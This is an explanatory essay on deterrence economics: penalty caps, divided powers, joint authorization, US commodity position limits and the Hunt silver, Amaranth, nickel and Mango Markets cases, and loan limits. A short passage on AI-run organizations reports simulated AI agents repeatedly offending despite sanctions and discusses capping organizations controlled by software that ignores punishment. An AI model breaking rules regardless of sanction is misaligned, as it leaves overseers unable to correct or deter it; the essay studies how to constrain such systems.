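# Limiting what one breach can gain: caps, divided powers and joint authorization as deterrents

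## Why a larger penalty can fail and what a cap on the gain changes

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment. Criminal law, tort law and much of financial regulation depend on it. A legislature sets a penalty for an act, and people who could gain from the act refrain because the penalty, weighted by the chance of receiving it, outweighs the gain. If too many people still find the act worthwhile, the usual remedy is a larger penalty.

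Another remedy is to limit how much anyone can gain from the act. Futures exchanges restrict the number of contracts one trader may hold. Bank regulators restrict how much a bank may lend to one borrower. Many constitutions give the command of the army and the control of its budget to different people. These limits have several purposes, but they all address a problem that larger penalties cannot solve. Some acts bring in so much that the offender can absorb the punishment or avoid it altogether. A general whose coup succeeds, for example, can avoid the treason trial he might have faced had it failed, because he now appoints the judges.

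### Breaches and caps

A *breach* is an act, or a coordinated set of acts, that breaks rules others trust the actor to keep. A *decisive breach* is one whose gain is large enough to outweigh any later punishment or make punishment impossible. A *cap* is a limit, set in advance, on what an actor can hold, do or control, regardless of its intentions.

Caps come in different units. Suppose a charity employs a treasurer. A *size cap* limits an absolute amount, say $100,000 held by the treasurer. A *share cap* limits a fraction of the whole, say a tenth of the charity's funds, so the dollar limit rises as those funds grow. A *rate cap* limits an amount per unit of time, say $5,000 of payments a day.

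The charity could also divide the power to act. Under *joint authorization*, an action takes effect only if several separate parties approve it, as when a cheque needs two signatures. *Separation of powers* divides authority so that no one body can complete a seizure of power alone. In a charity, this might mean that the treasurer cannot also appoint the auditor and choose the trustees. Both arrangements reduce what one party can gain by acting alone, though neither sets a numerical limit on the gain.

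### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1968) gave deterrence its standard mathematical form. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. If the offence yields an income Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, this is Y − pf, so the offence brings an expected loss once the expected punishment, pf, exceeds the gain, Y.

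For a firm or an institution it helps to split f into two parts. The *collectable penalty*, K, is the part of the nominal penalty that a court can actually take from the offender after the breach. The *continuation value*, V, is what the actor expects to earn in future if it keeps the rules, and would lose if caught breaking them. With g for the gain, the condition for deterrence is:

g < p × (K + V)

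Suppose a firm has $50m within a court's reach, makes $10m a year in profit, and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). Its future profits are worth $10m × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $90m today. If a regulator seizes the assets and closes the business, the firm loses $140m. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected loss is $70m.

A breach worth $500m therefore pays whether the statute sets the fine at $100m or $100bn, assuming the firm can move the money out of reach. Even certain punishment would not deter it, since the firm has only $140m to lose. If the firm could not move the money and every conviction also returned the whole gain, a breach worth more than $140m would still pay, because half the time there would be no conviction.

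The condition assumes the firm is risk-neutral. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which offences generally responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In the model, that pattern implies that offenders like risk. Such an actor values a gamble at more than its expected value, so deterring it takes a smaller gain or a larger expected loss than the condition implies.

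### Why raising the penalty stops working

Catching people is expensive, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, a society can keep the same deterrence at lower cost by cutting the probability of conviction and raising the fine in proportion, in principle until the probability is close to zero. He thought this was a likely reason why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives a related rule. If an injurer who causes harm h faces liability only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. For a $500m harm and a 50% chance of liability, the damages would be $1bn.

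The firm in the example, however, has only $50m. Becker had already noted that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and gave this as the reason for prison sentences for serious felonies. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and firms behave when they cannot pay what they owe. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. An electric utility with $100m might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, since $100m is the most it can lose. In the model, when injurers are liable for all harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

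A penalty can fail because the offender cannot pay it or because the offender escapes it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the "judgment proof" injurer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had often treated these as one problem. For large breaches, the two are connected through the gain. Becker observed that when the punishment is prison, offenders with higher earnings have reason to spend more on planning, good lawyers, appeals and even bribes. The same reasoning applies to an offender made rich by the offence itself, so the probability of punishment, p, falls as the gain, g, rises, and in the extreme case the offender takes control of the court.

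Raising the penalty can also lower p directly, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is very severe, as Becker mentions. A fine may also change what people take the rule to mean. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a 2026 paper on language models, contrasts the deterrence account with a study by Gneezy and Rustichini. In that study, daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickups, and the parents came late more often, apparently because they took the fine as a price.

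Several policies are meant to raise the collectable penalty rather than the nominal one. Shavell's 1986 list includes compulsory liability insurance, minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies and employers, and criminal sanctions. Each helps in some cases, but a minimum asset requirement may have to be very large. The firm in the example would need $910m in collectable assets, eighteen times what it has, to be deterred from a $500m breach at a 50% chance of punishment. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also exclude parties with few assets who ought to take part. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might be willing to cover an expected loss of $100,000 but may not have the several million needed to cover the worst case.

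Insurance does better on this point because the premium reflects the expected loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to developers of frontier AI and explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because a developer gains nothing by insuring against a liability it could never pay. But the insurer must be able to observe how careful its client is. In Shavell's model, a fully insured client takes no care if the insurer cannot observe it. Insurance also suits accidents better than deliberate breaches, since a policy that paid for a deliberate breach would remove part of the loss that deters it.

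### When to set a rule in advance

The alternative is to constrain the conduct beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares the two approaches on four points.

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when the parties understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the decision to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the offender's assets.
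- **Chance of escaping suit.** Regulation works better when victims may never trace the harm to its source.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability usually costs less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the second and third points as a formula. Once harm h has occurred, the expected penalty is q × min(h, y), where q is the chance of a suit and y is the party's assets. Any harm above y therefore does not affect the party's decisions. The regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation works better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when the parties are similar enough that a single standard fits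 most of them.

Using both liability and a standard is often best in this model. Liability pushes the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a milder one. Once q or y gets very low, though, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

A decisive breach is at that end of the range, because the gain far exceeds the offender's assets and also helps the offender escape punishment. Shavell's model covers accidents, in which the injurer saves on precautions but takes nothing from the victim, and it assumes that the chance of suit does not depend on the size of the harm. Both simplifications make liability look stronger than it would be against a large deliberate breach. Where offenders are solvent and easy to identify, the comparison can favor penalties, as the economist Craig Pirrong has argued for futures markets.

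To set a cap, a regulator still needs some idea of what the actor stands to lose and how the chance of punishment changes with the size of the breach.

### The largest cap that still deters

Return to the firm, and let the chance of punishment fall as the gain rises. Suppose that p = 0.5 − g/2000, with g in millions of dollars, until it reaches zero at $1bn. The firm still has $140m to lose, so deterrence requires:

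g < (0.5 − g/2000) × 140 = 70 − 0.07g

Collecting terms gives 1.07g < 70, or g < 65.4. The largest cap that still deters is about $65m.

| Gain from the breach | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Net result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 47.5% | $66.5m | −$16.5m |
| $65m | 46.75% | $65.5m | −$0.5m |
| $100m | 45% | $63m | +$37m |
| $500m | 25% | $35m | +$465m |
| $1bn | 0% | $0 | +$1bn |

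The expected loss shrinks as the breach grows, so the penalty is weakest when the firm has the most to gain. A $500m breach is profitable because the gain exceeds the expected loss, and a $1bn breach is profitable because the firm no longer faces any punishment. The cap keeps the firm in the top two rows, where an ordinary penalty is still large enough to deter it.

The highest cap that still deters a breach depends on the firm's prospects as well as its assets. If annual profits fall from $10m to $2m, the continuation value drops to $18m and that cap drops to about $33m. A cap that deters a prosperous firm can therefore fail when the same firm is close to bankruptcy, even if the rules stay the same.

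### Small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar conclusion by studying promises. Many agreements can't be enforced in court, and the parties keep them because cheating would forfeit future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. The value of those opportunities, called continuation value, protects a promise only while it exceeds the gain from cheating.

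In Schelling's example, two people each agree to send the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and whoever would pay first can see that. If they split the sum into a hundred instalments and take turns paying, neither can lose more than $10,000 to the other, and cheating at any step would save a small amount but end the whole arrangement. The temptation to skip the last instalment remains because no later payments depend on it, but skipping it gains only $10,000. Lenders who cannot rely on courts do something similar when they keep each loan below what the borrower would lose by defaulting.

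The technique also works for someone who wants to break a rule. Schelling points out that if the punishment "comes only in the large economy size", an offender can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. The remedy is to divide the punishment too, and to attach it to early, harmless acts. For example, a man who would kick a dog should face a modest penalty for each step he takes toward it.

A cap is often just another rule, and an actor willing to commit a large breach may be willing to exceed the cap first. But the cap creates an earlier offence. A firm that builds a $90m position when the cap is $65m has broken a rule before it has taken anything, while its assets are still in place and a regulator can still act. This helps only if someone is monitoring the position and the penalty for exceeding the cap is small enough that the regulator will impose it.

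### What the cap has to cover

The $65m figure assumes that the firm commits one breach and then faces the consequences. Suppose instead that it commits two $65m breaches at the same time, and that the chances of punishment are independent. The chance that at least one leads to punishment is about 72%, so the firm's expected loss is roughly $100m and its gain is $130m. The two breaches together are profitable, even though either alone would not be, because the firm can lose its $140m only once. The cap therefore has to apply to the total the firm can take before anyone responds.

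For the same reason, a rate cap has to be lower when detection is slower. If a regulator needs two years to notice a breach, a limit of $65m a year lets the firm take $130m. To keep the total to $65m, the annual limit would have to be about half as high.

Common ownership raises the same problem, because ten affiliates with a $65m cap each can take $650m for their owner. *Aggregation*, which means counting together the holdings or powers of formally separate actors under one control, prevents this, but it has to apply to the penalty as well. An affiliate with $5m in assets and no business of its own has an expected loss of only $2.5m at a 50% chance of punishment, so it would breach for a gain well below the cap. Shavell's proposal to extend liability to parent companies would help by putting the owner's assets back into K.

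Joint authorization changes the condition by dividing the gain. One party acting alone gains nothing, because its action has no effect without the others' approval. If n parties must conspire and share equally, each compares g/n with its own expected loss. For the $500m breach, with a 25% chance of punishment, each party like the firm in the example expects to lose $35m, so it would take fifteen parties to make each share smaller than that loss. In practice fewer may be enough, since any party can report the plan and so raise the chance of punishment. The calculation depends on *independence*, meaning that one party's failure or corruption does not make another's more likely, so fifteen signatories who all answer to one employer may count as a single party.

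### Deterrence and damage limitation

A cap *deters* if it makes a breach not worth attempting, and *limits damage* if it makes an attempted breach smaller. The same cap can do both, but at different thresholds. With a cap of $200m, the firm in the example still goes ahead, because a 40% chance of losing $140m is an expected loss of only $56m. The cap fails to deter the breach but reduces the damage from $500m to $200m. Becker similarly observes that prison reduces offences for a time simply because prisoners cannot commit them while inside.

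A physical or technical limit on damage, such as an account that releases no more than a set amount, works even if the actor does not care about consequences. A purely legal limit works only if the actor responds to penalties or an enforcer can step in quickly enough.

The distinction becomes important when the actor is a machine. An *AI-run organization* is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) traces the idea to legal scholarship written well before the technology existed, including Meir Dan-Cohen's "personless corporation" and Martin Petrin's company without leaders. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) separates these organizations from firms that merely use AI by who makes the overarching decisions. In a firm that merely uses AI, people still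 set the pricing rules and the merchandising strategy, while an autonomous business senses its market and adapts without constant human direction. In an early, small example, Anthropic tested its model Claude by having it run an office vending machine. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Claude's behaviour as problematic throughout.

It is not yet clear whether penalties deter such systems, and the early results are not encouraging. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. According to the paper, a language-model agent acts from its prompt and profile, so a sanction that doesn't change the prompt may not change the behaviour. Because nearly all the sanctions fell on one agent, this is closer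 to a case study than a general finding.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison. Groups of four played ten rounds in which each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. When players could punish one another, people's final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while the AI agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. The models included ones with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, so the result may not apply to the systems a company would put in charge.

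An AI agent usually has people behind it who can lose money. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organizations that run agents, and in another of its experiments a human operator did the cheating. If an AI-run organization has solvent owners who can change how it behaves, the deterrence condition applies to the owners, with their assets as K and their expected profits as V. But the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that anyone could give an algorithm legal personality by putting a limited liability company under its control. Such a company might have no owner with anything to lose. Unless its software responds to the prospect of punishment, a cap on the company can only limit damage, and the cap has to hold without the company's cooperation.

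## Position limits in commodity futures markets

The United States has capped the futures holdings of commodity speculators since 1938, and economists still disagree about whether fines would work better. Regulators use these caps, known as *position limits*, to prevent several kinds of disruption. The best understood is the *corner*, or *squeeze*, in which one trader controls so much of a market that others have to pay his price.

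### How a corner works

A *futures contract* commits a seller (the "short") and a buyer (the "long") to trade a fixed quantity of a commodity in a later month at a price agreed now. Farmers and millers use futures to lock in prices, and speculators take on the risk. Few of them want to exchange the goods through the futures market. Pirrong (1994) estimates in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* that traders close out more than 95% of contracts before delivery. Shorts do this by buying a contract, and longs by selling one.

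A short who wants to buy back his contracts needs a long who is willing to sell. If one trader holds most of the long contracts, he can refuse to sell and demand delivery of the goods. Pirrong illustrates the effect on price with a commodity that costs $8 a unit in a competitive market and $10 in a cornered one.

Suppose Chicago is the delivery point for a grain contract and has 4 million bushels available at $8 each. A trader buys contracts for 10 million bushels at that price, and in the delivery month he demands delivery of 6 million. The shorts hand over the 4 million in Chicago and have to find the other 2 million elsewhere, paying for freight and outbidding the mills that wanted the grain. Each extra bushel costs more than the last, and after those 2 million the next would cost $10. Any short who has not yet delivered will therefore pay up to $10 a bushel to get out of his contract.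 The trader sells his remaining contracts, for 4 million bushels, at $10 and makes $8m on them.

He also owns 6 million bushels of grain in a city that doesn't need them. When he sells, the price drops below $8, an effect that traders call "burying the corpse". If he gets $7 a bushel, he loses $6m on the grain, which leaves him an overall profit of $2m.

| Position (bushels) | Taken in delivery | Sold back at $10 | Gain on contracts | Loss on grain | Net profit |
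|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 6 million | 2 million | $4m | $6m | −$2m |
| 10 million | 6 million | 4 million | $8m | $6m | +$2m |
| 20 million | 6 million | 14 million | $28m | $6m | +$22m |

A trader who corners the market loses the same amount on the grain however many contracts he holds, so his profit grows faster than his position. Doubling the position from 10 million bushels to 20 million multiplies his profit by eleven, and at 8 million he loses money. A low enough position limit can therefore make a corner unprofitable even if nobody punishes it.

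Corners are risky for those who attempt them. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, mentions the Leiter wheat corner of 1898 and BP's propane corner of 2004, which both went wrong because more of the commodity arrived than the cornerer expected. Corners are also wasteful. During the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States to take advantage of the inflated price, and the cotton went back to England once the corner ended.

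### The Hunt brothers and silver

The most famous modern case involved Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil magnate. They bought silver and silver futures throughout 1979 and took delivery of much of the metal, which left less for others to deliver. They said they wanted protection against inflation. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce in January 1979 to a peak of $50 a year later. By then the Hunts and their partners, including wealthy Saudis, controlled roughly 200 million ounces in bullion and futures.

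No federal limit applied to silver. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had been moving away from limits. Berkovitz (2009), in *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*, recounts that an advisory committee recommended replacing limits with better monitoring in 1976. The 1938 rules for grain had allowed a speculator to hold no more than two million bushels (a size cap) and trade no more than two million in a day (a rate cap). The CFTC repealed all its daily trading limits in 1979.

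On 7 January 1980, COMEX, the main silver exchange in New York, limited each speculator to 10 million ounces and gave those above the limit until mid-February to comply. Two weeks later it stopped traders from opening any new positions, and the price of silver fell about $10 the next day. In late March the Hunts could not meet their brokers' demands for cash, and the price fell below $11.

These emergency measures hurt everyone who was long and helped everyone who was short. The Hunts complained that some members of the exchange's board stood to gain. Pirrong observes that any intervention by an exchange redistributes enough money to raise doubts about the exchange's impartiality. A limit set before anyone has built a position avoids most of this problem.

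The CFTC came to favour limits again. As Berkovitz reports, it argued that they might have prevented the silver episode, and it then required exchanges to set limits for every commodity without a federal limit. In 1992 it began to relax this requirement for some heavily traded financial contracts by allowing "position accountability", under which a trader who passes a threshold has to explain the position and may have to stop adding to it or reduce it.

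### The federal rule of October 2020

The current federal limits date from October 2020. A court had thrown out most of an earlier version in 2012, and the CFTC had proposed and abandoned several others. The rule covers 25 commodity contracts, including corn, cotton, gold, crude oil and natural gas, according to the CFTC's summary, *Position Limits for Derivatives*. Nine farm contracts already had federal limits, and the other sixteen gained them under the rule.

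The tightest limits apply in the *spot month*, when delivery is close. The CFTC sets each limit at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply and publishes it as a number of contracts, such as 1,200 for soybeans (6 million bushels). The live cattle limit falls from 600 contracts to 300 and then 200 as the end of trading approaches, when a cornerer has the most power.

In the grain example, with 4 million bushels available in Chicago, a 25% limit would be 1 million bushels. One trader at the limit could not use up the local supply. Ten traders would have to act together to hold 10 million bushels, and they would share the $2m.

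Outside the spot month, only the nine older farm contracts have federal limits. These are generally 10% of the first 50,000 outstanding contracts and 2.5% of the rest, so a market with 250,000 contracts would have a limit of 10,000. In its 2021 rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, the CFTC says it added no new limits for other months because corners and squeezes can happen only in the spot month.

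The largest exemption is for *bona fide hedging*, the use of futures to reduce a risk that comes from an actual business. A grain merchant with 20 million bushels in storage may sell futures against all of it. Without this exemption, the limits would stop firms from using futures for their main purpose. The 2020 rule widened the exemption for firms that buy futures to cover their future needs. Previously, these firms could hold no more than two months' worth in the last five days of trading, a restriction meant to stop anyone from sourcing huge quantities in a short period. The CFTC dropped this as a federal requirement and let exchanges decide whether to keep it. The rule also narrowed the exemption by barring banks and funds from treating most "risk management" positions as hedges.

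The CFTC also combines related accounts. A trader must count toward his limit any position whose trading he controls and any held by an entity in which he owns 10% or more, unless one of eight exceptions applies. One exception covers subsidiaries that trade independently of their owner.

The rule was still in force in 2026. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), published on 1 May, estimates that 776 traders and other parties have to file paperwork under it. According to the same document, a company that wants to keep its affiliates' positions separate under the aggregation rule is supposed to file a notice explaining why, but CFTC staff have promised since that rule took effect not to take action over certain aggregation requirements, and nobody files these notices. The regulator therefore has no routine record of who is claiming the exceptions.

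### The case for fines

Pirrong argues that nearly all of this is a mistake. He starts from conditions like those Shavell gave for preferring liability to regulation and claims that corners meet all of them.

Corners are easy to detect afterwards. The price at the delivery point rises sharply relative to prices in other cities and for later months, then collapses as soon as the contract expires. Unusually large shipments arrive before expiration and leave after it. Ordinary changes in supply and demand do not produce this pattern. A corner also takes a great deal of capital, so cornerers can pay a large fine, and demanding millions of bushels at an inflated price is a deliberate act. A fine about equal to the harm, imposed reliably, would therefore make corners unprofitable, so few people would attempt one and the courts would have few cases to try.

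Limits, by contrast, do harm all the time. Large speculators and investment funds are often best able to bear risk, and when a limit stops them from taking on more, it falls to traders who mind it more. Speculators also tend to be well informed, so their trades push prices toward the right level, which helps farmers decide what to plant and merchants decide how much to store. Pirrong objects in particular to limits on short positions and on positions held well before delivery, because a long trader's corner requires neither.

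He also doubts that a regulator can choose the right number. A market's vulnerability changes with harvests, stocks and freight costs, but limits stay the same for years, so they are too strict when grain is plentiful and too loose when it is scarce. The 2020 rule partly supports this. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2020), the CFTC raised the spot-month limits for most of the older farm contracts because deliverable supplies had grown, which implies that the old limits had become tighter than the 25% formula required.

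### Stopping a corner midway

Pirrong is especially critical of emergency intervention, such as the measures COMEX took against the Hunts. Regulators who step in early have not yet seen whether the price will collapse or the grain will flow back out, so they will stop some innocent traders and miss some guilty ones. They also have to watch the market constantly. The CFTC budgeted $5.2m for surveillance in 1994, and Pirrong thought the exchanges probably spent more in total.

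His other objection is that emergency action leaves traders with an incentive to attempt a corner. It restores roughly the competitive price, so a trader who is stopped still earns a competitive profit, and he earns much more if the regulator fails to act. Suppose the regulator stops half of all attempts. The trader with 20 million bushels makes $22m if he completes his corner. If he is stopped, he sells at the $8 he paid and loses nothing. His expected profit from trying is therefore $11m. To deter him, the regulator would have to fine each trader it stops more than $22m.

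This reasoning applies only partly to position limits. A trader who obeys a limit of 1 million bushels never acquires the power to corner the market, so he can't gamble on doing so. But if a trader who exceeds the limit is only required to sell the excess, he is in the same situation as the interrupted cornerer. The limit then needs its own penalty, or a mechanism that blocks orders that would exceed it, as some exchanges and brokers have for automated trading.

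The CFTC's 2020 rule is lenient toward anyone who can plausibly claim to be hedging. A firm whose hedge is not on the CFTC's standard list may exceed the federal limit as soon as its exchange approves, while the CFTC takes up to ten business days to review the request. If the need was sudden, the firm can exceed the limit first and apply within five business days. If the CFTC refuses, the firm must reduce its position within a commercially reasonable time, but the agency will not pursue a violation if the firm applied in good faith. This leniency makes sense for a merchant with an unexpected cargo to hedge, but it also means that a trader who can pass for such a merchant risks little by claiming the exemption.

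But the Hunts' experience suggests that an interrupted attempt can be very expensive. Pirrong's argument depends on the trader having bought at close to the competitive price. The Hunts kept buying as the price rose, partly because of their own purchases, and they lost more than a billion dollars when it fell.

### Why the fines rarely came

Pirrong's preferred system depends on courts convicting manipulators, but his own account of the case law shows them failing to do so. A US prosecutor had to prove that the price was artificial, that the accused caused it and that he intended to. Pirrong describes a series of rulings from the 1980s that made each of these nearly impossible to prove.

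*Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982) concerned corn futures, whose price rose 30% on the last day of trading in July 1973. Immediately afterwards, corn in the cash market cost 30% less than the final futures price. The CFTC's commissioners heard the case and did not accept this as proof of an artificial price. In *Cox* (1983), they decided that the accused could not have controlled the market because almost all the wheat in the United States was deliverable in Chicago. But shipping it there would have been extremely expensive, and a cornerer's power comes from that expense. The commissioners also blamed the shorts for not preparing to deliver.

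The ruling on intent in *Indiana Farm Bureau* did the most damage. The commissioners considered the trader's intent to hedge when it bought its contracts, not what it did with them in the delivery month. Pirrong calls the result a "manipulation option". A firm that acquires a large position for a legitimate reason can wait to see whether the market becomes tight and then charge what it likes.

Enforcement had improved little by 2017. In his later survey, Pirrong counts only one manipulation case that the CFTC won in court, and it did not involve a corner. A judge had dismissed the criminal charges over the propane episode. Congress had added a prohibition in 2010, but took its wording from securities law, which is aimed at fraud, and a trader can corner a market without deceiving anyone. Britain had brought no cases over corners under the European rules of the time, despite what Pirrong regards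 as strong evidence of a squeeze in cocoa in 2010.

The fines were also too small. In 1994 the maximum criminal fine was $100,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a firm, so even a trader certain to be convicted would have kept most of the $22m profit in the example, although an individual could also go to prison. A cornerer who starts out rich may also be unable to pay by the end. In 1988 a civil jury awarded more than $130m to Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that had lost money to the Hunts' scheme. The brothers, once among the richest men in the world, filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards.

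Pirrong recognizes these problems and proposes rewriting the law to ban the exercise of market power in the delivery month and to tell courts to use statistical evidence. His case for fines would be strong under such a law, but without it the chance of punishment is so low that a larger fine adds almost no deterrence. He concedes that preventive measures such as position limits are why the bad rulings had not led to an explosion of manipulation.

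These limits have the same gap, however. Pirrong reports that large commercial traders, who can claim the hedging exemption, carried out most of the major corners of recent decades. One of his examples is Ferruzzi, an agricultural company that took delivery of soybeans in Chicago in 1989 when it could have bought them elsewhere for about 30 cents a bushel less. Being a hedger can exempt such a firm from the limit and, under *Indiana Farm Bureau*, protect it from conviction.

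### Moving the position elsewhere

A limit also fails if the trader can hold the same position where the limit does not apply. In August 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange told Amaranth, a hedge fund, to reduce its very large positions in natural gas futures. Amaranth did so but took similar positions on ICE, an electronic exchange that was then exempt from federal position limits, so its total exposure stayed about the same. In September gas prices moved against it and it lost around $6bn.

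Attempts to punish the fund's head trader, Brian Hunter, did not go well either. The federal energy regulator fined him $30m for manipulating settlement prices earlier that year. Pirrong counts this as a success, but an appeals court had already cancelled the fine in 2013 because the case fell under the CFTC's jurisdiction. The CFTC settled with Hunter for $750,000 in 2014.

Congress extended limits to markets like ICE in 2008, and the 2020 rule generally adds up a trader's positions across exchanges and private swaps. Natural gas is still an exception. The CFTC normally allows 2,000 contracts in the spot month, but a trader who holds no contracts that require physical delivery may instead hold 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and another 10,000 in private swaps. With two exchanges, the total is 30,000, fifteen times the basic limit. The ban on holding physical-delivery contracts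 makes a corner harder, since a trader with only cash-settled contracts cannot demand any gas.

A smaller gap is that, in most commodities, a swap that requires delivery a day earlier than the futures contract usually does not count toward the limit. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the two are economically much the same. The CFTC acknowledged that trading could shift to such swaps but thought the difference in price risk would discourage it.

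A more dramatic case occurred in the nickel market in March 2022. Tsingshan, a Chinese metals company, had a short position of more than 150,000 tonnes, most of it in private deals with banks. Only about a fifth was directly on the London Metal Exchange (LME), which could not see the rest. When prices rose, Tsingshan and other short sellers had to put up more cash or buy back their positions, and on 8 March nickel more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne. The LME stopped trading and cancelled that morning's transactions, worth billions of dollars, because it feared that losses at those prices would bankrupt several of its members.

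Tsingshan was the victim of this squeeze, so a limit would have had to apply to its short position. Pirrong regards limits on shorts as unnecessary for preventing corners, but the nickel episode provides a different reason for them, because the position had become so large that the exchange would not let the market's contracts be enforced. The LME later began to require regular reports of off-exchange positions.

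The cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets had no effective position limit. Its software lent money to customers against the current value of their positions. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts with about $10m and sold futures on 488 million MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token, from one account to the other. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges Mango used for its prices, raising the price from about 4 cents to as much as 91 cents in under an hour. The software treated his paper profit as collateral, which let him withdraw about $110m of other customers' assets.

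Eisenberg identified himself within days and called his actions legal. He returned about $67m after Mango's token holders voted not to pursue criminal charges. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. The judge ruled that prosecutors should not have brought the commodities charges in New York, because Eisenberg had acted from Puerto Rico. The judge also threw out the remaining charge, wire fraud, because there was insufficient evidence that he had made a false statement to the platform.

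This breach was very hard to punish, even though it met two of Pirrong's conditions. Everyone could see what had happened, and the trader had clearly done it on purpose. A limit of 48.8 million tokens, a tenth of what Eisenberg held, would have cut his paper profit from the same price rise to a tenth, while pushing up the price would have cost him just as much. But a limit per account would not have been enough, because anyone can open many anonymous accounts on such a platform. Mango would have needed a ceiling on all positions in the token combined, or on the total that customers could borrow against it.

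### Evidence on whether limits reduce manipulation

It is hard to tell how many corners position limits have prevented. Pirrong documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, and far fewer in modern times. But the government told the Supreme Court in 1923 that corners had already become infrequent after 1900, decades before the first federal limits on speculators. Congress also outlawed manipulation in 1922, so the limits cannot explain all of the later decline. They also did not eliminate the problem. Pirrong's list of alleged manipulations since then includes soybeans in 1989 and cotton in 2011, when both markets had federal limits.

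The CFTC's economists began reviewing the research on position limits while the agency was drafting its rule. They never finished, and the agency's chairman declined to release the review. Conaway (2016), as chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, made the draft public in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*. The economists found the evidence inconclusive and concluded that no statistical method could settle the case for or against limits.

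Most of the studies the economists reviewed are about whether speculation moves prices, not whether limits prevent corners. Studies that test whether speculators' positions help to predict later prices mostly find no harmful effect, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model. Studies that test whether prices and speculation move together often find a link, though both could be responding to something else, such as the state of the economy. The economists also complained that data on who was trading were incomplete, and that it was hard to learn anything about limits from markets that already had them.

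The review's firmer conclusions are that very large positions and outsized market power pose risks to a market, and that more speculation should generally improve prices and reduce unwarranted volatility. A limit that catches only the very largest positions is consistent with both findings, but the review gives no number for that limit.

In its final rule, the CFTC took the view that Congress had already decided that position limits work, and that the law required the agency only to determine which commodities needed them. It therefore did not try to answer whether limits work.

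## Limits on lending to one borrower and on one bank's market share

The CFTC's economists could not say how large a position limit should be. But for loans, at least in simple cases, economic theory implies that the debt has to stay below what the borrower would lose by defaulting. A lender can sometimes calculate that loss.

### A loan limit at which default never pays

Suppose a farmer borrows every spring for seed and fertilizer and repays every autumn. He has nothing a court could seize, so the only penalty for default is that nobody will lend to him again. Whether he repays depends on his continuation value, here the value of future loans to him.

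Let L be the amount he owes each autumn, interest included, in thousands of dollars. Suppose borrowing on this scale raises his yearly income, after repayment, by v = 0.2L − 0.004L². The second term is there because each extra bag of fertilizer helps less than the one before. If he values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, future borrowing is worth v × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9v. He repays as long as that is at least as much as he owes:

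L ≤ 9 × (0.2L − 0.004L²)

Dividing by L gives 1 ≤ 1.8 − 0.036L, or L ≤ 22.2. The largest safe loan leaves him owing about $22,200.

| Owed each autumn | Yearly benefit of borrowing | Value of future borrowing | Does he repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,600 | $14,400 | Yes |
| $20,000 | $2,400 | $21,600 | Yes |
| $25,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 | No |
| $30,000 | $2,400 | $21,600 | No |

The farmer would do best with a loan on which he owed $25,000, but no lender can safely offer it. The limit also depends on how much he cares about the future. If he valued next year's dollar at 80 cents, future borrowing would be worth only 4v, which is less than L for every loan, so he could not borrow at all.

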